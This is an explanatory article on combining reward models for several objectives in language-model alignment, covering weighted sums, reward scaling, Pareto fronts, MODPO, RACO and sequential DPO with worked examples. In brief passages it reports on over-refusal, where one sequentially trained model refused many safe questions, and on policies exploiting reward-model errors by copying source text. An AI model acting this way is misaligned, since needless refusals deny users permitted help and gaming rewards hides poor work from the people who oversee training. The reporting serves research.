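# Combining reward models for several objectives: how secondary rewards are added to a primary one

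## Reward models, weights and trade-offs

A reward model is a model, usually a language model, that gives text a numerical score for some quality such as helpfulness or safety. Developers use these scores to train other language models. The model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often want more than one quality, such as answers that are both helpful and safe, or both correct and short. A common approach is to score each aim separately, with its own reward model or a simple rule, and combine the scores into a single training signal. The *primary objective* is the aim that training must not sacrifice. A *secondary objective* is a further aim that the developer adds, although some researchers rank the two equally.

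The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early version, in which labellers wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained one reward model to predict which output the labellers would prefer, and then trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to score well on it. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. But a single score had to reflect everything the labellers cared about, and OpenAI noted that the average labeller's preference is sometimes the wrong target, for instance when a text disproportionately affects a minority group. With a separate reward model for each judgement, developers can decide how much each should count. Choosing these weights is harder than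 it looks, mostly because of what a reward model's score measures.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Few people can say whether an answer deserves 6.2 points or 6.9, but most can say which of two answers they like better. The training data for a reward model therefore usually consist of pairs: a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that the labeller chose, and a response $y_l$ that the labeller rejected. To get from pairs to scores, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

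$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

Fitting the model is then a classification problem, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out. Developers take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to minimise the loss

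$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the pairs in the data. If the network scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, that pair contributes a loss of about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response two points below, the loss is about 2.13. Nothing in the data states what any score should be. The scores are whatever numbers best reproduce the labellers' choices.

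Reward models are far from perfect at predicting labellers' choices. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes on comparisons of helpfulness. On comparisons outside the training data, the models picked the labeller's choice between 67% and 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the shortfall presumably comes from disagreement among labellers. More worrying, reward models with almost the same accuracy disagreed on new text. Two models from different pretraining runs, each picking the best of 16 answers, chose different ones more than half the time. A reward model's score is therefore an estimate, and should be trusted most on text similar to what the labellers saw.

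### Training the policy against the score

The model in training is called the *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the loop. The policy generates a response to a prompt and the reward model scores it. A frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, computes how likely it would have been to write the same text. The algorithm then updates the policy on the score minus a charge for drifting away from the reference model. Written as a goal, with $R$ for the reward, this is

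$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into repeating a few high-scoring answers. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty limits how far a policy can go in exploiting the reward model's errors but does not correct those errors.

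This goal has an exact solution, and much of the later theory rests on it. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the goal. With a little algebra the goal becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

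Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Developers approximate it with reinforcement learning, using algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

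### Several rewards and their weights

Now suppose there are $n$ objectives, each with its own reward $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The standard move is to give each one a weight $w_i$, with weights that are not negative and sum to one, and to add up the results. This *weighted sum*, which papers often call linear scalarization, takes the place of the single reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

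Here $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ is shorthand for the sum, and $\propto$ means "proportional to".

The weights can change which response the policy favors. In a small example with $\beta = 1$, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often. Response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while B scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, A totals 1.6 and B totals 1.2. The ratio of their probabilities under the best policy is $e^{1.6}/e^{1.2} = e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$, so the policy gives A about 60% of the time. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A totals 1.2 and B totals 1.4, so the policy gives A about 45% of the time. The two responses are equally likely when the weights are 2/3 on helpfulness and 1/3 on safety.

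The outcome depends on $\beta$ as well as the weights, because a lower $\beta$ penalizes drift less and so lets a small lead in the weighted sum have a larger effect on the policy. With the first pair of weights and $\beta$ cut to 0.1, the gap of 0.4 becomes a gap of 4 in the exponent, and the policy gives A 98% of the time.

The full procedure is called *multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback* (MORLHF). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. Labellers judge responses separately on each objective, for example once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the developer trains a reward model on each set of judgements. The developer then picks weights and runs reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of their rewards. To get a model with a different balance, the developer picks new weights and repeats the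 reinforcement learning with the same reward models.

### What a weight means without a common scale

How much a weight of 0.2 makes safety count depends on the units of the safety score. If the developer triples every safety score in the earlier example, B earns 6 for safety and A still earns 0. With the weights still at 0.8 and 0.2, A's total stays at 1.6, but B's rises to 2.0, and A's share falls from 60% to 40%. Tripling the scores has the same effect as tripling the safety weight to 0.6, because only the product of weight and score enters the formula.

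In principle, the Bradley-Terry fit does give the scores a unit, since a one-point gap between two answers raises the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one from 50% to 73%. This unit measures how predictable the labellers' choices are, not how much those choices matter. If labellers nearly always agree on which of two answers is more dangerous but often split on which is more helpful, the safety scores will spread more widely than the helpfulness scores, and safety will have more influence at the same nominal weight.

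The mismatch gets worse when one of the scores does not come from preference pairs. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), on training a medical model, identifies this as the main obstacle to combining rewards, because some of its scores are 0 or 1, from a checklist, and others are continuous outputs of a reward model. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) tests the same problem in a text-to-speech system. When each reward was not divided by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), the audio quality score rose faster in training and SS, the score with the smaller spread, rose more slowly.

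Dividing each reward by its spread puts the rewards on a common scale, but the spread changes as the policy changes. *Quark Medical Alignment* therefore computes its statistics once, from responses that the policy writes before reinforcement learning begins, and keeps them fixed. *ORPG* (2026) also uses fixed statistics, from a set of prompts reserved for the purpose, to calibrate helpfulness and safety scores. A common scale makes weights comparable across rewards, but it doesn't ensure that the weights are right. If nearly all responses to a set of prompts are equally safe, the safety scores hardly vary, and dividing by that small spread inflates trivial differences to the size of important ones.

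A second defect of reward models trained on preferences is that their scores carry an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which preference data cannot reveal. Adding 100 points to every response to one prompt changes neither the gaps between their scores nor the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on those gaps. The offset is harmless for the weighted sum. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by such an offset lead to the same best policy. In the formula for that policy, the offset multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels.

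Other ways of combining scores are not protected against offsets. Suppose a cautious developer judges each response by its lower score, so that a high score on one objective can't make up for a low score on the other. In the example, A's lower score is 0 and B's is 1, so B wins. If the safety model adds an offset of 5 to both responses, A has scores of 2 and 5, B has 1 and 7, and A wins, though no labeller has changed a judgement. Eisenstein and colleagues encountered this problem when they combined several reward models for the same quality, because the models' minimum and median are meaningless unless the models share an offset. They fixed it by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The same concern applies to *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which infers a separate set of weights for each prompt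 by comparing the scores that different reward models give to the preferred response. As written, its formula would turn an offset in one model into a larger weight for that model's objective.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, remove the offset another way, by subtracting from each score the score of a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it is the 85th percentile of the scores of the untrained policy's own answers. They then apply $\log \sigma$ to each difference and add the results. Each transformed score is the log of the probability that the response beats the reference on that objective. If the judgements on different objectives are independent given the prompt and response, the sum is the log of the probability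 that the response beats the reference on all of them.

Wang and colleagues transform the rewards before adding them because a plain weighted sum lets a response make up for failing on one objective by excelling on another, and rescaling the rewards by constants doesn't fix this. They compare a response that has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities with one that has a 45% chance on the first quality and 99% on the second. Most people who want both qualities would choose the first response, but the sum of raw Bradley-Terry scores is the same for both, so training favours neither. After the transformation, the first response gains on the second by a factor of about 1.8. When Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, the transformed sum beat the plain sum at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. Another language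 model, which had played no part in the training, judged the results. The drawback is that someone must choose the references, and a poor choice sets the threshold for "good enough" too high or too low.

### The Pareto front

Conflicting objectives leave a range of defensible outcomes, which is usually described in terms of whether one policy dominates another. *PA2D-MORL* (2026), a paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning, defines a policy as dominating another if its expected reward is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes of policies that no other policy dominates. On the front, improving one objective always makes at least one other worse.

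The first four rows of the table show the best policies in the running example for four choices of weights, with $\beta = 1$. The last row shows a clumsy alternative that gives A half the time and otherwise refuses to answer. A refusal earns 0 for helpfulness and 2 for safety.

| Policy | How often it gives A | Expected helpfulness | Expected safety | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 0) | 73% | 1.73 | 0.54 | Yes |
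| Weights (0.8, 0.2) | 60% | 1.60 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Weights (0.6, 0.4) | 45% | 1.45 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Weights (0, 1) | 12% | 1.12 | 1.76 | Yes |
| A or a refusal, half each | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

There is no reason to choose the policy that refuses half the time, because the policy with weights (0.6, 0.4) is both more helpful and safer. Choosing among the other four requires a judgement about how much helpfulness a gain in safety is worth, which the scores don't measure.

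The table also shows that outcomes are not proportional to weights. Doubling the safety weight from 0.2 to 0.4 raises expected safety by only 37%. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn engineers that doubling the reward for power output will not usually make a power plant's controller produce twice the power. With a real language model, nobody knows in advance how outcomes will change with the weights, so developers have to train with a weight to find out its effect.

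Two complications arise when researchers draw such fronts from real experiments. First, a policy can gain reward by drifting from the reference model, so Zhou and colleagues also aim to keep the KL divergence from that model low, and compare methods on it. Second, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that a weighted sum with fixed weights may miss parts of the front if the front bends inwards.

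### Protecting one aim, or offering many balances

*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) roughly divides earlier work on combining rewards into methods that combine reward models with tunable weights and methods that produce policies all along the Pareto front.

Some developers want a single model with one main aim, such as helpfulness or accuracy, and need to add safety, brevity or correct format without badly damaging it. A weighted sum is little help here, because a large enough gain in brevity will outweigh a wrong answer. Methods for this problem therefore restrict how the secondary reward applies. For mathematical problems, *ORPG* compares the lengths of correct responses only, and switches the length objective off when every response in a group is wrong, so that a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) instead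 maximises the primary objective while keeping each secondary objective above a threshold that the developer sets. This guarantees a minimum for the secondary objectives but not for the primary one, which can rise only as far as those thresholds allow.

Other developers want to serve people who disagree about the right balance. A medical service and a fiction-writing tool might reasonably choose different points on the same front. MORLHF can reach both, but it needs a full training run and a separate copy of the model for each. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts the requirement at N training runs for N preferences, and adds that N is in practice much larger than the number of objectives. Hayes and colleagues also object to engineers settling the weights before training, because the engineers are guessing at the preferences of the people the system will serve, and those people never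 see the alternatives. Methods for this problem are designed to train once, or once per objective, and leave the choice of balance until later.

Terminology varies, and "marginal reward" is easy to confuse with "margin reward". "Marginal reward" can mean any extra reward that a response earns from a secondary objective, such as points for brevity on top of points for a correct answer. "Margin reward" is a specific term in MODPO, the multi-objective version of DPO that Zhou and colleagues introduced. MODPO fits the primary preference using a loss that includes, as an offset, the weighted difference in secondary reward between the two responses in a pair.

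## Secondary rewards as a margin in MODPO

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) aims for the same policy as MORLHF without using reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues rank the objectives equally, but their loss treats them differently. The policy trains on preference pairs for one objective, which therefore acts as the primary objective. The others enter the loss as scores, which are the secondary rewards.

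### From the DPO loss to the MODPO loss

DPO rests on the formula for the best policy, in which a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term measures how much more likely the best policy makes a response than the reference model does. The second contains $Z(x)$, known as the partition function, which nobody can compute but which is the same for every response to a prompt. It therefore cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference between two rewards counts. What remains is $\beta$ times the *log-ratio gap*

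$$h_\pi = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

which is positive when training has shifted the policy towards the chosen response. The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with $\beta h_\pi$ in place of the difference in reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big]$$

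The policy also serves as the reward model. If labellers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, this corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the preferred response's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is 10 higher than the other's.

For MODPO, take a primary reward $r_k$ with weight $w_k$ and one secondary reward $r_s$ with weight $w_s$, where the weights sum to one. The same rearranged formula holds with the combined reward on the left:

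$$w_k\, r_k(x,y) + w_s\, r_s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Solving for the primary reward gives

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w_k} \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{w_s}{w_k}\, r_s(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{w_k} \log Z(x)$$

Labellers who compare responses on the primary objective follow $r_k$, by assumption. The probability that they prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is therefore $\sigma$ of the difference between the two values of $r_k$. The partition function appears in both values and cancels again:

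$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\, h_{\pi^*} - \frac{w_s}{w_k}\big[r_s(x,y_w) - r_s(x,y_l)\big]\right)$$

Nobody knows the true secondary reward, so Zhou and colleagues put a trained reward model $\hat r_s$ in its place. They then look for the policy that makes the labellers' actual choices most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\, h_\pi - m\right)\right], \qquad m = \frac{w_s}{w_k}\big[\hat r_s(x,y_w) - \hat r_s(x,y_l)\big]$$

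The term $m$ is called the margin reward, or margin. With several secondary objectives, $m$ becomes a sum of such terms. The method is otherwise the same as DPO, and the change takes two extra lines of code.

The loss uses the factor $\beta/w_k$ because the labels reflect the primary reward at full strength, while the policy should follow only a fraction $w_k$ of it. With a weight of 0.8 and no secondary difference, the gap that best fits a reward difference of 1 falls from 10 to 8. As $w_k$ approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, so this loss cannot train a policy for the secondary objective alone.

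Because the margin has a minus sign in front of it, a secondary reward that favours the chosen response lowers the number inside $\sigma$ and so raises the loss. Training then reduces the loss by widening the gap in that response's favour. As in a weighted sum, the arbitrary offset in the secondary scores cancels, but their scale does not.

Other variants of DPO use "margin" to mean something else. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form of losses with a *target margin*, an amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. A target margin strengthens the preference in the data, whereas MODPO's margin comes from a different objective and can have either sign.

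### How a secondary reward can reverse a choice

Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, $\beta$ is 0.1, and one response beats another by 1 point on the primary reward. The loss is lowest when the number inside $\sigma$ equals that primary difference, which gives

$$h = \frac{w_k\,\Delta r_k + w_s\,\Delta r_s}{\beta} = \frac{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2\,\Delta r_s}{0.1}$$

where each $\Delta r$ is the primary winner's score minus the other response's. The last column of the table assumes that the reference model gives both responses equally often.

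| Secondary difference | Margin | Log-ratio gap | Odds, primary winner to loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.5 | 12 | about 160,000 to 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | about 3,000 to 1 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 4 | about 55 to 1 |
| −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| −5 | −1.25 | −2 | about 1 to 7 |

With a secondary difference of −2, the policy still clearly favours the response that labellers preferred on the primary objective. At −5, it favours the other response. The choice flips once the secondary loss exceeds $w_k/w_s$ times the primary gain, which is four times here. Raising the primary weight to 0.9 raises this threshold to nine times, but no weight below one removes it. The margin therefore does not protect the primary objective by itself. A developer who wants that protection has to add it, for instance by capping the secondary scores so that their difference cannot outweigh a clear primary preference.

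The reversal also depends on labellers disagreeing. A primary difference of 1 means that 73% of them pick one response and 27% pick the other. Each label pushes the policy towards the response that the labeller picked, and the margin changes only the strength of that push. In the last row of the table, before any training, a label for the primary winner pushes with a strength of 0.22 and a label for the loser with 0.78. Weighted by how often each label occurs, these pushes become 0.16 and 0.21, so the net push is towards the loser. With only one label per pair, as is common in preference datasets, the policy can learn such a reversal only by generalising across similar pairs. How closely a real policy follows the formula has to be tested.

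### Training in two stages

The first stage produces one margin reward model for each secondary objective. The second stage trains one policy for each set of weights, using the MODPO loss on the primary preference pairs. The margin reward models stay the same for every policy.

Zhou and colleagues obtained the reward models in different ways. In their question-answering experiments, they skipped the first stage and used public reward models. In their safety experiments, they ran ordinary DPO on harmlessness comparisons and used the resulting policy's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, as the harmlessness reward. This first stage also produces the policy for a helpfulness weight of zero, which the MODPO loss cannot train. They also tried a conventional reward model with a single numerical output, and tried swapping which objective supplied the margin. None of the three variants was clearly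 best.

When the margin comes from a DPO policy $\pi_s$, substituting its log-ratio into the loss gives a simpler picture. MODPO becomes ordinary DPO with strength $\beta/w_k$ and a different reference model, proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,w_k}\; \pi_s(y \mid x)^{\,w_s}$$

This is a blend of the original reference model and the policy for the secondary objective. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reference point for primary training lies one fifth of the way from the original reference model to the harmless model in log-probabilities.

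Zhou and colleagues show that MODPO can work without preference data for any objective. A developer can label pairs of responses at random and put every real objective into the margin. Random labels favour no response, so on average they add nothing to the combined reward, and the policy learns only from the margin.

### Tests against reinforcement learning

The original experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The safety task used 10,000 comparisons from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts that tend to provoke harmful answers. For each pair of answers, labellers had judged separately which was more helpful and which was less harmful. Zhou and colleagues took the preference pairs from the helpfulness judgements and used the harmlessness judgements for the margin. Starting from a reproduction of Alpaca, an early instruction-following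 model, they trained policies at six weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

They compared MODPO with MORLHF and three cheaper baselines:

- **Best-of-$n$** samples many answers and returns the one with the highest combined score.
- **DPO soups** average the parameters of models that DPO trained on separate objectives.
- **DPO loss weighting** runs DPO on both sets of comparisons at once and adds up the two losses with the chosen weights.

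In the synthetic version of the task, the same two public reward models relabelled all the pairs and scored the trained policies, so the training labels were consistent with the evaluation. MODPO's front of helpfulness against harmlessness was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of $\beta$, 0.1 and 0.5. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to learn through reinforcement learning because a refusal is enough. MODPO's lead was larger at $\beta = 0.5$, but its policies were also a little further from the reference model, which accounts for some of the gain. MODPO beat DPO soups and DPO loss weighting at both values of $\beta$.

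The other version used the human labels. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's answers were less harmful than the starting model's. GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, because doing so for such prompts violated GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again produced the better front.

For long-form question answering, LLaMA-7B answered questions from a Wikipedia passage. Overall human preference was the primary objective, and the margin came from a reward for relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO beat MORLHF in all three combinations at similar KL divergence, though by less on completeness. The relevance and accuracy rewards scored each part of a sentence +1 or −1, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that these coarse scores made reinforcement learning noisier. MODPO also beat MORLHF by a large amount in a test with three objectives at once.

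These question-answering results are weaker evidence than the safety results because the same reward models guided training and scored the outcome, so a policy can score well by exploiting their errors. When the weight on human preference was low, some policies copied passages from the source, which avoids false statements and omissions but makes a poor answer.

The savings in computing are clearer. Training one policy on the safety task took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. On question answering, it took 9.4 with MODPO and 34.0 with MORLHF. MODPO doesn't need to generate new responses during training, and it doesn't need a value function, the extra model PPO uses to estimate future reward. Like MORLHF, it still needs a separate run for each set of weights.

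Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used automatic judges rather than people and tested no more than three objectives. They did not try multi-turn dialogue or mathematics. They also assume that people's preferences combine linearly, which may be false. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* criticizes this assumption more strongly and lists MODPO among methods too limited to recover the whole Pareto front. Its evidence comes from synthetic data with a known true front, where existing methods fell short of it.

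### When the labels conflict

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, tested MODPO on data with conflicting preferences, which should be hard for it. They call a pair of responses conflicting if the objectives favour different responses. In BeaverTails, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in 54% of pairs. In HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the share is 12% with three objectives and 18% with five.

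Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted, and trained Alpaca-7B on each. MODPO's fronts got worse on both datasets as the share of conflicting pairs rose, more so for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. DPO soups also got worse, and at 90% they came close to the model from before training.

Dropping the conflicting pairs is not a good fix because it would discard over half of BeaverTails. Li and colleagues also found that policies trained on low-conflict data covered a narrower range of trade-offs as the weights changed. If the two objectives nearly always agree in the data, the policy can learn little about how they differ.

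When the objectives disagree about which of two responses is better, one remedy is to have the model write a better one. The model samples new responses, criticises and revises them, and keeps one only if it scores above both originals on every objective. It is then trained to prefer the new response to each original, so the objectives agree. On BeaverTails, this raised the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards by an average of 2.1 and 3.0 over the baselines. The method depends on the model being able to write such a response and on the DPO policies scoring it correctly.

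### RACO and the case against reward models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the conflicting pairs and change how the model learns from them. Their method, RACO, uses no reward models. One of their objections to MODPO is that it requires separate reward models for different weight configurations.

MODPO requires retraining only the policy for each weighting, not the reward models. Zhou and colleagues state that developers can train the margin reward models once for all weightings or take them from public sources, and they used public ones in their question-answering experiments. *One Model for All* (2026), which criticises MODPO on other grounds, also describes it as training one language model per preference given the reward models. The misunderstanding that the reward models must be retrained too may come from Zhou and colleagues'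 terminology, since they call each finished policy an implicit "collective reward model" for its particular weights. Chen and colleagues also list MODPO as a method that does not let users specify weights, although the weights appear explicitly in its loss.

RACO removes the first stage, so it avoids training a reward model for each secondary objective. But like MODPO, it takes the weights as an input to training, so each point on the front still needs its own training run. Chen and colleagues trained a new policy for each weighting they plotted.

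RACO starts from DPO loss weighting, which differs from a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose both objectives have labels for the pair in the example above, with reward differences of 1 on the primary objective and −5 on the secondary. Then 73% of labellers pick the first response on the primary objective, and fewer than 1% do on the secondary. A weighted sum of losses is lowest when the policy's implied preference for the first response equals the weighted average of those two percentages, about 59%. The log-ratio gap is then +3.5, so the primary winner stays ahead, whereas MODPO's gap is −2.

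Loss weighting gives the primary objective some protection that MODPO lacks, because the most a secondary failing can do is turn all of the secondary objective's labellers against a response. With a primary weight of 0.8, a response that more than 62.5% of labellers prefer on the primary objective can never lose, however badly it does on the secondary one. But loss weighting barely distinguishes a serious secondary failing from a disastrous one, because labellers would be nearly unanimous about both.

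Chen and colleagues want to fix a weakness in the training steps. Each objective's loss has a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which that loss changes fastest. If two gradients conflict, a step along their weighted sum can improve one objective and worsen the other. RACO first computes the weighted sum, then adds a correction of limited length, made from a mixture of the objectives' gradients, that favours whichever objective would otherwise improve least.

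Chen and colleagues took this correction from earlier work on multi-task learning and found that it often favoured the objective the user cared about less by too much. They therefore cap each objective's share in the mixture at its weight. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the uncapped shares are 0.1 and 0.9, the capped shares are 0.1 and 0.2. The correction then favours the second objective by 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

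Chen and colleagues prove that wherever RACO converges, the gradient of the plain weighted loss is zero. RACO therefore has the same target as DPO loss weighting, and any advantage must come from the path training takes or which solution it reaches. They acknowledge that the proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

The first experiments with RACO used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had labeled which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one counted as more concise. The two objectives conflicted in 60% of pairs, where the better summary was the longer one. With weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on conciseness, RACO improved both quality and conciseness on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the rival methods generally improved quality but made summaries less concise. RACO also had the best Pareto front on both models.

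One rival was DPO loss weighting. The other was *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which also adds up one loss per objective. It uses the average log-probability of a response's words as the reward, so it needs neither reward models nor a reference model. In the original version, the algorithm draws the weights at random instead of letting the user choose them. The distribution it draws from is based on how confidently the model predicts the text when the prompt emphasises each objective.

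Results on BeaverTails were more mixed. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's answers with the baselines', instructing it to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with 53% to 77% of the verdicts. At lower helpfulness weights it lost several comparisons, receiving only 43% of the verdicts in one. Chen and colleagues point out that in those cases RACO traded a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, which a judge with those instructions would not reward.

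The RACO experiments also used a correction whose size was tuned for each family of models, from 0.4 to 0.8. More importantly, they did not include MODPO. They show that correcting the gradients works better than adding up losses, but they don't show whether RACO works better than using a margin.

### Training on one objective after another

If the margin comes from a DPO policy, MODPO has already trained one model on the secondary objective before it starts on the primary one. A simpler procedure is to continue from that model. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, show that in theory this loses nothing. For a helpfulness reward $r$ and a safety reward $g$ with relative weight $\lambda$, the best policy factors into two steps:

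$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(r + \lambda g)/\beta} \;=\; \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta}\big)\; e^{\lambda g/\beta}$$

The bracket is, up to a constant, the best policy for helpfulness alone. A developer can train that policy first, use it as the new reference model, and then run DPO on safety with strength $\beta/\lambda$. This gives the same result as optimising both rewards together, and it needs no margin or separate reward model. The order of the two steps doesn't matter, because multiplication is commutative.

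Wachi and colleagues overstate how much more flexible stepwise training is than MODPO. They say MODPO needs DPO for every objective and responses that carry information about both objectives. But MODPO's margin can come from any scoring model, including the error classifiers in the question-answering experiments, and such a model can score responses that nobody has labelled for safety. The scores must be accurate on those responses, though, a requirement that stepwise training avoids.

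When Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and then on safety, the model became much less harmful and only slightly less helpful, as judged by GPT-4. Reversing the order usually gave comparable results, but they differed noticeably at one setting. Wachi and colleagues suspect that limited model capacity or imperfect optimisation caused the difference.

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, are less willing to trust the second round to preserve the first. Their second-round loss has the same form as MODPO's:

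$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h_2 - \alpha\beta h_1)\big]$$

For each of the second round's preference pairs, $h_2$ is the log-ratio gap between the new policy and the first-round policy, and $h_1$ is the gap between the first-round policy and the starting model. The margin now represents the earlier objective, which training should not sacrifice. It strengthens the update when the two objectives agree on a pair and weakens it when they disagree.

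Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives plain sequential DPO. Lou and colleagues compared this with $\alpha = 0.1$ on Llama 2 models, training first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. They had added harmless but useless refusals to the data to make the two objectives conflict more. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 chose the answers from the version trained with the margin in 78% to 82% of comparisons on helpfulness, but in only 40% to 42% on harmlessness.

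The effect on refusals was starker. On 200 safe questions, the model trained with the margin never refused, while the model from plain sequential training refused 62.5% of them after one epoch of the second round and 46% after five.

In another test, a model was trained on four objectives in turn, each rewarding a different marker word. With plain sequential training, almost every response contained the word rewarded last, and none contained all four. With the margin, half contained all four.

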